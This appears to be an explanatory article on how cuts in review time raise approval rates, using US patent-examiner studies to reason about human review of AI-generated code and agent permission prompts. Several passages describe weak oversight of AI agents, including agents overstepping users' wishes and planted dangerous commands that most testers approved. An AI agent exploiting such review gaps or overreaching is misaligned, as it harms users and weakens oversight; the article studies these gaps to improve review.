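# How reviewer time budgets shape approval rates for AI-generated work

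## What is a review time budget, and what can an approval rate tell us?

Much of the work that AI systems produce takes effect only after someone approves it. A programmer reads a code change before it becomes part of a product, a user allows or refuses a command that an AI agent proposes, and increasingly another AI model does the checking. Each check takes time, and the time available for checking is limited. How reviewers' decisions change when they have less time per item is an old question in patent examination and a fairly new one for AI output. The worry is that hurried reviewers approve more work, and that the additional work they approve should have been refused.

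Suppose a programmer has six hours a day for review and finds twelve pull requests in the queue each morning. A pull request is a proposed change to a body of code, which a reviewer accepts, sends back or closes. The programmer can spend half an hour on each. If colleagues then start writing code with AI and the queue grows to twenty-four, either each pull request gets fifteen minutes or half of them wait until the next day, when another twenty-four arrive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the load per reviewer did roughly double at a software company whose management had called for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer.

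*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on keeping AI output within the limits of human review, expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time each item needs at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available. For the programmer with twenty-four changes, V × L is twelve hours and C is six, so either some changes go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review than it needs.

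L is the time needed to review an item, and the *review time budget* is the time allotted to it. In the example, the budget is fifteen minutes if the programmer divides the day evenly among the items. For an AI reviewer, which is a model that accepts or rejects work, often another model's, the budget is the computation allotted to one item.

The *approval rate* is the share of reviewed items that the reviewer accepts, whether or not they deserve it. The *defect rate* is the share of submitted items that a reviewer ought to reject or send back for correction. The *false approval rate* is the share of those defective items that the reviewer accepts. The *default outcome* is what happens to an item if the reviewer finds or writes nothing, and it varies considerably between settings. A US patent examiner who sets out no ground for refusal must grant the patent, an unanswered pull request normally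 stays open, and a coding agent that asks before running a command has to wait for the answer.

Review time budgets fall within a larger research field called *scalable oversight*, which seeks ways to supervise AI systems whose output is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. Research in the field has mostly focused on difficulty. *Confirmation bias* (2025), for instance, describes the common set-up as a weaker but trusted judge overseeing a powerful model that isn't fully trusted. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds expert understanding, and they know of no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes. Review time budgets are part of this neglected problem of volume, since the programmer could judge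 all twenty-four of those changes well with enough time.

### Time allotted and time spent

A review time budget is an expectation, and reviewers may spend more or less time than it allots. The main study of the subject, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017), examined how patent examiners' behaviour changes with the hours allocated to them. Frakes and Wasserman explain that the US patent office sets a quota of work credits, which implies an expected number of hours per application. Examiners may average those hours over their caseload, so an easy application can free time for a hard one, although the office presses them to meet the quota every two weeks.

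Many patent examiners also work longer than their quota implies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed examiners in 2015 and received 2,669 responses, according to Government Executive (2016). It estimated that 70% of examiners lacked the time for a thorough examination under a typical workload. About the same share had worked voluntary or unpaid overtime in the previous six months to reach their minimum production goals, FEDweek reported. If examiners make up part of a cut in their own time, reducing the allotment by two hours reduces actual review time by less than two hours. Each hour of review lost then has a larger effect than the effect measured per hour cut from the allotment.

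With AI agents, the time users spend on review often falls even though nobody has cut the time allowed. Users can study a permission prompt for as long as they like, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about its coding agent, describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Software logs can also mislead because they most readily record elapsed time. A change that waited two days and then got four minutes of attention looks like a two-day review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) separates review time from elapsed time when it compares automated with human review. The automated system's median review time was 35% lower. The difference in time to close was far larger, but that time includes waiting in the queue, so it does not measure the difference in scrutiny.

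### One approval rate, several kinds of review

Suppose 100 items come in and the reviewer accepts 80. At least three quite different situations fit that count.

| Situation | Sound items accepted | Defective items accepted | Approval rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good work | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0% |
| Lenient reviewer, weaker work | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 80% | 50% |
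| Misguided reviewer, good work | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 100% |

The misguided reviewer refuses twenty sound items and approves every defective one. This is an extreme case, but nobody who sees only the figure of 80 can rule it out. For both the lenient and the misguided reviewer, a quarter of the approved items are defective (20 out of 80). The share of approved items that are defective is therefore different from the false approval rate, though the two are easy to confuse.

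In symbols, let d be the defect rate, f the false approval rate and s the share of sound items that the reviewer accepts. Then

approval rate = (1 − d) × s + d × f.

That is one equation with three unknowns. Even if a reviewer approves every sound item (s = 1), the approval rate is 1 − d × (1 − f), and many pairs of d and f give the same rate.

Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the lenient reviewer's approval rate rises from 80% to 90%. The work may have improved, with the defect rate halving from 40% to 20% while the reviewer remains equally lenient. The reviewer then approves 10 defective items per hundred submitted, down from 20. Alternatively, the work may be unchanged and the false approval rate may have risen from 50% to 75%, in which case the reviewer approves 30 defective items. The defect rate could also have fallen to 30% while the false approval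 rate rose to two thirds, which would leave the number of approved defective items at 20. A falling approval rate doesn't necessarily mean stricter review either. If the defect rate rises to 60% and the reviewer approves 60% of the defective items, the approval rate falls to 76%, but 36 defective items are approved.

When defects are rare, the approval rate reveals even less about how many a reviewer catches, because the formula multiplies f by d. If one item in a hundred is bad and every sound item passes, a reviewer who catches every defect approves 99% and one who catches none approves 100%, a difference a manager is unlikely to notice.

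Permission prompts may well be close to this situation. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, and that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The 97% is therefore compatible with excellent review, and it can't show how often users approve dangerous commands. To measure that, Anthropic had a research vendor swap one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command and record what 1,053 paid testers did with it. Only 143 of them caught it, a false approval rate of 86%. There are two reasons for caution in applying this rate to ordinary users. The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check.

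The approval rate for these prompts also seems to have risen from an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%, cited by Resilient Cyber, but we can't separate the possible influences using the two percentages alone. The commands may have become safer, or users may have grown more tired. The mix of prompts that reach a person has probably changed too, since by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking. Such rules presumably remove routine commands first, which should lower the approval rate on the remaining prompts.

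### Telling lax review from better work

We could tell them apart with random assignment of items, a later independent check of quality, and records of what the reviewer did.

Randomly assigning items to reviewers or time budgets makes the defect rate the same on average in each group, so a systematic difference in approvals must come from the reviewing. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on AI agents that overstep their users' wishes, randomly assigned people to groups but did not randomize which actions they reviewed. One group approved the agent's actions one by one and accepted 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, a false approval rate of 40%. The other group wrote permission policies beforehand and saw prompts only for actions that their policies referred back to them. Their false approval rate was 67%.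 Because the two groups judged different selections of actions, the comparison can't show whether writing a policy made people judge less carefully.

Even perfect random assignment doesn't show which verdicts are correct. If reviewers with more time reject more items, they might be catching defects or finding fault with sound work. Telling these apart requires a check that is independent of the original verdict. For code, He and colleagues looked at reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) and follow-up bug fixes, because they argued that the share of changes merged is a poor measure of quality once review has become lenient or automated. They acknowledge that these signals miss many defects and don't capture how hard the code will be to maintain.

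Later checks are also limited because they usually cover only what the reviewer approved. An auditor who re-examines the 80 approved items in the table will find 20 bad ones for both the lenient and the misguided reviewer. The auditor must also check the rejected items to learn that one reviewer has a false approval rate of 50% and the other has a rate of 100%. Planting known defects avoids this problem because the tester knows the right answers in advance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests for people who approve the actions of financial agents, with the planted action blocked before it can do harm. These tests are somewhat artificial, though, because they include only defects that the tester thought of.

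Records of the reasons reviewers give for refusals, the edits they request and the minutes they spend help explain why approvals changed. He and colleagues, for example, separate reviews that contain a human-written comment from silent approvals. If approvals rise while comments and reasons become rarer, weaker checking becomes the more likely explanation, though reviewers would also have less to say if the work had improved. A reviewer can also make many corrections and still review badly, as the misguided reviewer in the table would. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists rejection rates, reasons and time invested among the things to verify, but cautions that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of desirable oversight.

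Missing records are ambiguous too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review activity on 61% of the agent-written pull requests it studied, but people may have read some of these closely and merged them without commenting. For AI research, Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct method, in which auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, who must explain it without AI assistance. This tests whether anyone understood the work, which click logs can't show.

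### Why look at patents?

Patent examination offers some evidence of all these kinds. Examiners decide on individual applications, and the office sets the hours for each according to the technical field and the examiner's grade, a step on the federal pay scale. For an artificial intelligence application, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, as Frakes and Wasserman confirmed in interviews with former supervisors. The files record each decision, the grounds for rejection and which earlier patents and publications the examiner found. The European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application, judge many of the same inventions, so their decisions provide a later sign of quality. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners grant more patents as their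 hours per application fall. Naito treats this finding as an instance of a general rule about reviewers under pressure, but describes the underlying capacity condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The rule still needs to be tested on AI output.

Two differences make it hard to apply the findings on patent examiners directly to users approving AI commands, and one is scale. Examiners have about 20 hours per application on average, and searching for earlier work often takes up to half of that, according to Patent Progress (2025), which describes a later GAO report. An examiner who loses a few hours can shorten the search, but a user with only a few seconds for a command may never begin one. Losing the same fraction of review time could therefore have a much larger effect on users, or hardly any if they weren't checking anyway.

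The other difference is that patent applicants negotiate. They amend their claims, dispute the examiner's reasons and can restart the process after a supposedly final rejection. Examiners told the GAO that many applicants first file claims so broad that they obscure the invention, then send long, complicated amendments that examiners have even less time to review. A grant often comes at the end of this negotiation, which can take years and involve an attorney. A coding agent may also try another route after a refusal, but it doesn't negotiate in this way, and a reviewer can approve its command or code change with a single click.

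## What happened to patent grants when examiners had less time?

Frakes and Wasserman followed examiners through promotions that reduce their hours per application and found that they granted more patents. In the files, the promoted examiners also appear to search less and make fewer of the rejections that take the most work. It is harder to tell whether the additional patents were mistakes, because nobody has a list of the correct decisions.

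### How an examiner reaches a decision

A patent application describes an invention and lists claims, which define what the patent would protect. Applicants must disclose earlier patents and publications they know are relevant, but they don't have to search for them. The application goes to an art unit, a group of eight to fifteen examiners who work in the same technical field, and the unit's supervisor assigns it to one of them.

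The examiner reads the application and searches for earlier work, known as prior art. She can reject a claim without searching if its subject matter can't be patented, if the invention has no use, or if the application doesn't describe it properly. To reject a claim as not new, she has to find a single earlier document that covers all of it. To reject a claim as obvious, she may need several documents that each cover part of the invention, and she has to explain why a person skilled in the field would have found it obvious to combine them.

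An application might claim a bicycle lamp that turns itself on at dusk and dims when the rider stops. The examiner might find a street lamp that turns itself on in one patent and a bicycle lamp that dims in another, and she would then have to explain why a lamp designer would have combined them. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so if she has found only the street lamp when her time runs out, she has to grant the patent unless she has another ground for rejection. This is true even if she suspects that a few more hours of searching would turn up the dimming lamp.

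Most applications don't succeed at first. The examiner sends a letter rejecting some or all of the claims, which starts a negotiation with the applicant. Of the applications that Frakes and Wasserman studied, 72% received at least one rejection for obviousness, 56% for lack of novelty, 36% for inadequate description, and 10% for unsuitable subject matter or lack of usefulness.

The patent office (USPTO) calls its work credits counts. Every application is worth two, according to USPTO's *FY26 Examiner PAP Changes*, a set of slides on its appraisal rules for fiscal 2026. Examiners earn the largest part with their first decision letter, since most of the work comes at the start. Faile, in *Examination Time and the Production System*, gives the formula for the two-week quota:

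counts = examining hours × seniority factor × 2 ÷ hours per application in that field

The seniority factor is 0.7 at grade GS-7, 1.0 at GS-12 and 1.35 at GS-14. An examiner who spends 72 hours examining in a field rated at 16.6 hours per application has a quota of 6.1 counts at GS-7 and 11.7 at GS-14. At two counts per application, that allows 23.7 hours per application at GS-7 and 12.3 at GS-14.

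Budens (2014), testifying to Congress for the examiners' union, said that the patent office had set most of these goals decades earlier and had not adjusted them significantly since 1976. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Prioritizes Quantity Over Quality, Says GAO* (2025) reported that the GAO criticised the office's emphasis on volume in 2016 and again in 2025, when it found it in the office's output measures, performance evaluations and incentives.

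### Following examiners through their promotions

Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with herself at different grades, rather than comparing GS-14 examiners with GS-7 examiners, because those who stay long enough to reach GS-14 may have been more generous from the start. They collected 1.4 million applications filed since March 2001 and decided by July 2012. They matched these to staff lists, obtained through freedom-of-information requests, to work out the grade and length of service of some 9,000 examiners. Each promotion cut the allotted hours by roughly 10 to 15%.

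Their main regression covers 1.15 million applications and has this form:

grant = examiner + year + grade + error

The outcome is 1 if the examiner granted the patent and 0 if she didn't. The examiner term accounts for each examiner's lasting generosity or strictness, and the year term accounts for changes that affected the whole office. The grade term measures how much more often the same examiner granted patents at one grade than at another, such as GS-12 compared with GS-7. Since supervisors assign applications roughly at random within an art unit, the applications should be about equally good at each grade.

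According to the revised working paper of December 2014, the grant rate was 19.0 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, a large difference given that examiners granted 68% of all applications in the data. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if every examiner had GS-7 hours, the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points and the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. This calculation assumes that time explains the whole difference between grades.

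The 19.0-point figure is the highest in a range of estimates. The estimate falls to 14.4 points with controls for the applicant's size, the technology and the time from filing to decision. It is 10.8 points in a version that separates out years of service, and 9.3 among the smaller group of examiners who rose from GS-7 to GS-14 during the period. All of these are substantial, but 19.0 points is probably too high.

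Frakes and Wasserman also checked whether examiners received similar applications at each grade. Examiners can't change whether an applicant is a large or a small organisation, so if applications were assigned randomly, the share from large organisations should stay the same as examiners are promoted. The share was stable only from about GS-11 or GS-12 upward. It rose by 4.5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-12, which suggests that the most junior examiners received somewhat more applications from small organisations and individuals.

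This imbalance alone could explain very little of the 19.0-point rise in the grant rate. Even if large applicants succeeded 20 percentage points more often than small ones, a 4.5-point shift in their share would raise the grant rate by only 0.9 points. The greater concern is that applications may also have differed in ways the data don't record. The comparison is therefore more reliable from GS-11 upwards, where about two thirds of the rise (12.6 points) occurred.

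If examiners grant more patents because they have less time to build a case for refusal, the files should contain signs of less thorough work. Frakes and Wasserman measured obviousness rejections as a share of the different types of rejection that an application received. This share averaged 45% and was 4.4 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. They also checked who had contributed the earlier documents listed in each granted patent. Examiners had contributed 55% on average, and applicants the rest. The examiners' share was 4.0 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7.

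Both changes fit with examiners searching less, but they are modest compared with the rise in grants, and both measures are crude. The data show whether an application received an obviousness rejection, but not how many claims the rejection covered or how hard it was for the applicant to overcome. The citation measure is available only for granted patents, and the mix of granted patents changes as examiners grant more. The citation measure would also fall if applicants disclosed more documents themselves.

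Small changes in examiners' work on obviousness could plausibly affect many decisions. In *The Patent Lottery*, Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI examiners, set to differ in traits such as strictness, judge the same 100 applications, all taken from appeals. The AI examiners disagreed most at the obviousness stage, and those disagreements led directly to different final decisions. However, the simulation didn't vary how much time the examiners had, so it doesn't show that time pressure has the same effect.

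### Were the additional patents weak?

Frakes and Wasserman couldn't identify which patents examiners would have rejected with more time, so they looked at averages. If an examiner grants more patents after a promotion and the average quality of those patents falls, the additional patents are presumably below average.

Their most striking evidence comes from renewals. US patent owners must pay periodic fees to keep their patents in force, and one they let lapse was probably not worth much. Across the sample, owners renewed 89% of patents at four years and 72% at eight. Patents that an examiner granted at GS-14 had a four-year renewal rate 21.7 percentage points lower than those the same examiner granted at GS-7, and an eight-year rate 41.7 points lower.

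These falls in renewal rates are suspiciously large. If giving every examiner GS-7 hours would lower the grant rate from 68% to 54%, then examiners grant about 54% of applications at GS-7 and 73% at GS-14. About a quarter of the patents they grant at GS-14 (19 out of 73) would therefore not be granted with GS-7 hours. Even if owners had let all of these additional patents lapse and renewed the others as before, the average renewal rate would have dropped by at most 26 points, well short of the 41.7-point fall at eight years. The four-year fall is possible, but only if owners abandoned more than four in five of the additional patents at the first fee.

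So the additional grants can't be the whole reason for the fall in renewals. The eight-year estimate may be particularly unreliable because it covers only applications filed since March 2001 and granted by 2005, which moved through the system quickly. The renewal figures suggest that the additional patents were weaker, but they are a poor guide to how much weaker.

Citations provide less support. Heavily cited patents are usually more valuable than uncited ones. Citations per patent rose by about 5% between GS-7 and GS-11 and then declined. At GS-14 they were 1.4% below the GS-7 level, a difference well within the margin of error. A measure of how widely the citations spread across technical fields followed much the same pattern.

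Frakes and Wasserman suggest that citations rose at first because GS-7 examiners had received weaker applications. This explanation is reasonable and fits the larger share of small applicants among those examiners' cases. If it is right, the relevant change is the decline of about 6% from GS-11 to GS-14. But the comparison behind the 19.0-point headline figure, GS-14 against GS-7, shows no significant loss of quality as measured by citations.

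Another weakness of renewals and citations is that they measure a patent's value rather than its legal validity. An owner may keep renewing an obvious patent because it brings in licence fees, or abandon a valid one because nobody bought the product it covers.

### A second opinion on drug patents

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, came closer to measuring validity. They studied patents on drugs that US regulators had approved and checked whether the European Patent Office had also allowed a patent on the same invention. The European decision could serve as a second opinion in most cases, because over 86% of the drug patents had a European counterpart, compared with 27% of US patents in general.

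Drug companies usually obtain several patents for each drug. A primary patent covers the active ingredient, and secondary patents cover other features, such as a slow-release capsule. Frakes and Wasserman expected a shortage of time to matter more for secondary patents. An active ingredient has a definite chemical structure, which the patent office has good tools to search for, and the rules on when a similar compound counts as new are fairly clear. An examiner judging a slow-release version of a known drug has to search more widely and decide whether the idea was obvious.

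After examiners were promoted, the share of the secondary patents they granted that the European office also allowed was 9.7 percentage points lower than in the year before (standard error 2.1), based on patents granted in the year after the promotion. Among active-ingredient patents, the drop was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, though with only 162 observations a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The 7.4-point difference between the two kinds of patent is larger than chance would readily explain.

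The European office had dealt with some applications first, and the US examiner may have been able to read its search report, which would save her some of the searching. A promotion appeared to have a weaker effect in those cases and a stronger one where no European report was available, as one would expect if examiners were short of search time. Frakes and Wasserman describe this evidence as only suggestive.

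If the same holds for AI output, cutting review time should do little harm where reviewers have a quick and reliable check, such as a good set of automated tests for code. It should do more harm where they have to search for faults. We can't tell from the patent data whether this is true of code.

The European allowance rate was roughly flat in the year before promotion, then fell sharply, stayed low for several quarters, and gradually returned to about its previous level by the end of the first year after promotion. Because the rate was flat beforehand, the drop is unlikely to have merely continued an earlier decline. The drops from successive promotions also don't accumulate in full. Three promotions separate GS-11 from GS-14, but with experience held constant, the secondary patents that GS-14 examiners granted did only about 10 points worse in Europe than those from GS-11 examiners. Frakes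 and Wasserman think that examiners may improve with practice and be set back each time their hours are cut. The 9.7-point figure is therefore best read as a short-run effect.

Lawsuits provided a further check. Makers of generic drugs can challenge a patent before it expires, and they mostly argue that it is invalid. Secondary patents were litigated somewhat more often when the examiner had granted them after a promotion, but the increase came with a slight lag and the estimates are imprecise.

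The European office can make mistakes, and its rules aren't identical to the American ones. The US office grants a patent that the European office refuses about 3.4 times as often as the reverse. If the European office has stricter standards, some of the additional patents it refused may still be valid under US law. The sample is also unusual because every patent in it belongs to a drug that reached the market. Still, a drop that appears at promotion, and mainly where examiners have the most searching to do, is the best evidence so far that lack of time leads examiners to grant unsound patents.

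### Would examiners decide correctly with enough time?

Frakes and Wasserman conclude that examiners short of time may be granting invalid patents. Their conclusion rests on the stated assumption that examiners with enough time will, on average, make the correct decision. But the examiners with the most time are also the newest. If GS-7 examiners refuse sound applications because they are inexperienced or overcautious, some of the later rise in grants is a correction. In the approval rate formula, the share of sound items accepted (s) may have risen along with the false approval rate (f).

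We can estimate the mix very roughly from the European decisions. GS-11 examiners get roughly 50% more time than GS-14 examiners, and Frakes and Wasserman found that drug applications were about 12.8 percentage points more likely to succeed with GS-14 hours. If GS-14 examiners grant 68% of drug applications, the average for all fields, then about 19% of their drug patents would not have been granted with GS-11 hours. For these patents to lower the European allowance rate by 10 points, the European office would have to allow them about 50 points less often than the others, perhaps 40% of the time instead of 90%.

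On these figures, more than half of the additional patents would have failed in Europe, but a good many would have passed. The calculation combines estimates from two samples (all drug applications, and secondary patents on approved drugs), so the 40% could be well off. Still, it shows that average quality can fall even when a fair number of the additional grants are correct.

*Screening Property Rights for Innovation* (Matcham and Schankerman, 2023) challenges the gloomy view of patent examination more directly. Matcham and Schankerman built a structural model of the choices open to applicants and examiners, then estimated the preferences and error rates that best reproduce the recorded decisions. Their data cover about 55 million decisions on 20 million patent claims between 2010 and 2015.

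To judge whether a claim was valid, they needed a standard that didn't depend on the examiner's decision in that case. They converted the text of each claim into a set of numbers and measured its distance from the nearest claim in any earlier patent. A claim too close to an earlier one should fail. They set the threshold by finding the smallest distance each examiner had accepted and using the largest of these values. This assumes that the strictest examiner applies the law correctly.

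In the model, applicants exaggerate their claims in the hope of broader protection, by about 8% on average. The examiner searches for earlier work, with some error, and decides whether to grant or reject. Her payoff from granting is

credit − θ × R

where the credit is what she earns towards her quota, R is the share of claims that she thinks she ought to reject, and θ is how much it bothers her to grant such claims. Matcham and Schankerman call θ intrinsic motivation, and they estimate that it is high. In one technology centre, a typical GS-12 examiner who knowingly grants a completely invalid patent suffers a loss equivalent to 2.25 credits, which is more than the two credits she earns for granting a patent in the first round.

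Matcham and Schankerman find that more than 80% of claims are too close to earlier patents when the application arrives. By the time the office grants a patent, negotiation has reduced the share of invalid claims to about 7%. About 19% of granted patents still contain at least one invalid claim, but most of these claims are close to the threshold. In *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination*, Matcham describes the screening as "relatively effective" and attributes much of this to well-motivated examiners. When he and Schankerman reduced motivation in the model to 15% of its estimated level, the share of granted patents with an invalid claim rose from 19% to 89%. Removing all credits after the first round made almost no difference.

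The other kind of error is failing to protect a valid claim. The model estimates that around 36% of the applications that inventors abandon contain at least one such claim. The notes to the podcast *How well does patent screening work?* (Phillips and Schankerman, 2026) report a similar figure, about a third, from the latest version of the research. Schankerman argues there that people pay too little attention to this error because nobody can point to an invention that never got its protection. These estimates also give some reason to doubt that every refusal by a GS-7 examiner is correct.

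If giving all examiners GS-7 hours would lower the grant rate from 68% to 54%, as the promotion study estimates, about one in five patents was granted only because examiners had less time than that. If every claim in those patents were invalid, and they had as many claims as other patents, about a fifth of all granted claims would be invalid. Matcham and Schankerman estimate that 7% are. The lower estimates of the promotion effect would narrow this gap, and the two studies cover different years, but the results are hard to reconcile unless many of the additional patents were largely sound or their model misses many invalid claims.

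There are good reasons to think it misses some. If even the strictest examiner is too lenient, the threshold is too low. The distance measure also compares each claim with only one earlier claim at a time. The bicycle lamp could be some distance from both the street lamp and the dimming lamp and still be an obvious combination of the two. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners made rejections for obviousness less often as their hours fell. An earlier journal article could also make a claim invalid, but the measure covers only patents.

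Matcham and Schankerman are right that the grant rate is a misleading measure of screening. About 70% of the applications in their data became patents, but most of these protected less than the applicant had first asked for. They also found that GS-14 examiners were much less likely than others to negotiate for more than one round. If that is partly because they have less time, then some of the harm from having less time may be broader claims in patents that the office would have granted anyway. A study that records only whether an examiner granted the patent would miss this harm.

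Giving examiners more time could still be worthwhile even if screening is effective on average. *Patent screening, innovation, and welfare* (Schankerman and Schuett, 2022) used a different model of the patent system and found that more intensive examination would bring large gains to society.

The structural model also doesn't directly show what happens when an examiner loses hours, because it doesn't include her search time. In the model, the size of her search errors depends on her motivation, and she faces no pressure to finish other applications in time for a quota. Matcham and Schankerman estimate that the typical GS-14 examiner is about 60% as motivated as the typical examiner at lower grades. They suggest that examiners become jaded, and point out that the promotion study can't separate such a loss of motivation from a change in incentives or in the cost of an examiner's time. But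 an examiner who is as motivated as before but has too little time to search would probably also look less motivated in their model.

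## How much does approval rise for each cut in time?

A 10% cut in a US patent examiner's allotted hours is associated with a grant rate about 3 percentage points higher, or about 1.7 points higher after adjusting for years of experience. Both figures come from comparing the hours allotted to each examiner grade with the grant rates in the promotion study. Those hours vary by slightly less than a factor of two, so the figures are a poor guide to reviewers who have minutes or seconds.

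### Hours and grants, grade by grade

The hours in this table are for artificial intelligence applications, one of the fields with the longest allotments. The grant figures are percentage-point differences from GS-7 and cover all technologies combined. Both come from Frakes and Wasserman.

| Grade | Hours per AI application | Change from previous row | Grant rate relative to GS-7 | With experience controls |
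|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | | 0 | 0 |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | −12% | +2.8 | +1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | −11% | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | −10% | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | −13% | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| GS-13, partial signatory authority | 25.3 | −8% | +16.1 | +7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | −8% | +19.0 | +10.8 |

GS-13 appears twice because examiners at that grade can earn partial signatory authority, which lets them issue only the opening decision letter without a superior's signature. At GS-14, signatory authority covers all decisions.

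Calculating percentage points per hour from this table would be misleading, because the hours are for one field and the grant rates are for all fields. An examiner of compound tools, one of the simplest fields, gets 19.7 hours at GS-7 and 10.2 at GS-14. She loses less than half as many hours as the AI examiner but the same share of her time, so it is safer to measure the cut as a percentage.

At GS-14 an examiner has 52% of her GS-7 hours, a fall of about 48%. Each 10% cut applies to what the last one left, so it takes about 6.2 of them to get there:

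0.9^6.2 ≈ 23.4 ÷ 45.1 ≈ 0.52

Dividing 19.0 points by 6.2 gives about 3 points per 10% cut in time, and dividing 10.8 points by 6.2 gives 1.7. These rates are calculated from the published figures, and Frakes and Wasserman don't report them. The calculation attributes the whole difference between grades to time, which is disputable.

Other ways of measuring the hours give a somewhat larger rise in approval for each cut in time. In slides for *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman put the average across all fields at 28.7 hours for GS-7 examiners and 16.3 for GS-14, a fall of only 43%. On those hours, a 10% cut goes with a grant rate 3.5 points higher, or 2.0 points with experience controls. For drug applications, the grant rates of GS-11 and GS-14 examiners differ by 12.8 points. That is 3.3 points per 10% cut if GS-11 examiners get 50% more time, the rough figure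 Frakes and Wasserman use, but the average hours in their appendix, 24.6 and 17.8, give GS-11 examiners only 38% more time, which raises the result to 4.2 points.

A 10% cut in review time would plausibly raise the approval rate by about 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points, or 17 to 42 more patents per thousand applications.

### Does each cut matter equally?

Without experience controls, approval rises fairly evenly, by 2.6 to 3.8 points with each promotion. With the controls, more than half of the rise (5.8 of 10.8 points) comes with the last two promotions, although these reduce the hours by only 15%. Examiners may absorb early cuts by working more efficiently and only later start to skip necessary work. But the last two promotions also bring signatory authority, so lighter supervision may explain some of the larger rise there.

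The effects of the first few steps are also hard to estimate after controlling for experience. Only 16% of examiners who have been at GS-7 stay there for more than a year, so grade and experience rise almost together. The small increases at GS-9 and GS-11 in the last column therefore don't show that the first cuts are harmless.

The data also don't establish which mathematical curve describes the relationship. A fixed number of points for every 10% cut fits the 19.0-point series well. A fixed number of points for every hour lost fits it tolerably, as does a rise in proportion to 1 ÷ hours. All three stay within 2.5 points of the estimates, but they diverge quickly outside the observed range. If the AI allotment fell by half again, from 23.4 hours to 11.7, the grant rate would rise by another 10 points on the per-hour curve, 20 on the percentage curve and almost 40 on the 1 ÷ hours curve.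 Since examiners grant about 73% of applications at GS-14, the 1 ÷ hours curve would take the rate past 100%, so it must flatten at some point that the patent data don't show.

The quality of granted patents also falls further as review time is cut further. Frakes and Wasserman studied about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. The two foreign offices' allowance rate was 4.8 percentage points lower for patents granted at GS-11 than for those granted at GS-7, and 7.0 points lower for those granted at GS-14 (standard error 2.1). This extends the evidence of weaker patents beyond drugs, though the fall is modest.

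We can estimate roughly how weak the additional patents were. With experience controls, they make up about 15% of the patents granted at GS-14 (10.8 out of 73). To lower the average success rate abroad by 7 percentage points, their own rate would have to be about 47 points below that of the other patents. That is close to the gap of about 50 points calculated earlier for drug patents.

The timing fits this explanation less well. Most of the fall in foreign allowance occurs by GS-11, when the experience-adjusted grant rate is only 1.6 points higher. That small an increase in patents could hardly lower the foreign allowance rate by 4.8 points, even if all the additional patents failed abroad. The estimate is imprecise, and examiners may have allowed broader claims in patents they would have granted anyway. The experience controls may also remove some of the real effect of time at the lower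 grades.

### What happened when examiners got more time?

In February 2010 the patent office gave every examiner two more hours per application, whatever their grade or field. This is a useful test because examiners got the extra time without being promoted.

In *Online Appendix to Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman compared drug patents from the two years before the change with those from the two years after it, again using the European Patent Office as a second opinion. Among secondary patents, the European allowance rate rose by 9.1 percentage points according to the appendix's text, but by 10.0 points (standard error 5.2) according to its table. Among active-ingredient patents, the rate changed little (−1.6 points, standard error 3.7).

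The allowance rate for secondary patents had not been rising before the reform. It jumped in the first six months afterwards, but only the estimate for the next six months is statistically significant.

The direction of the effect supports the time explanation, but its size is hard to believe. Two hours is about a tenth of the average drug allotment. GS-11 examiners get 38 to 50% more time than GS-14 examiners, yet their secondary patents do only 9 or 10 points better in Europe. Two hours could hardly make as much difference. With 520 patents in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 20 points, so the true effect may be far smaller. There was also no control group, so any other change around 2010 in how either office treated drug patents would distort the result. Frakes and Wasserman present the comparison as a check on their promotion results rather than a precise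 measurement.

These figures concern the quality of granted patents, not the effect on the grant rate. Examiners across all fields have about 18 hours on average, so two more hours would roughly reverse a 10% cut. If adding time works like removing it, the grant rate should have fallen by about 3 percentage points, or 1.7 using the experience-adjusted figure. A fall of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year changes.

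### Why doubling the time is an extrapolation

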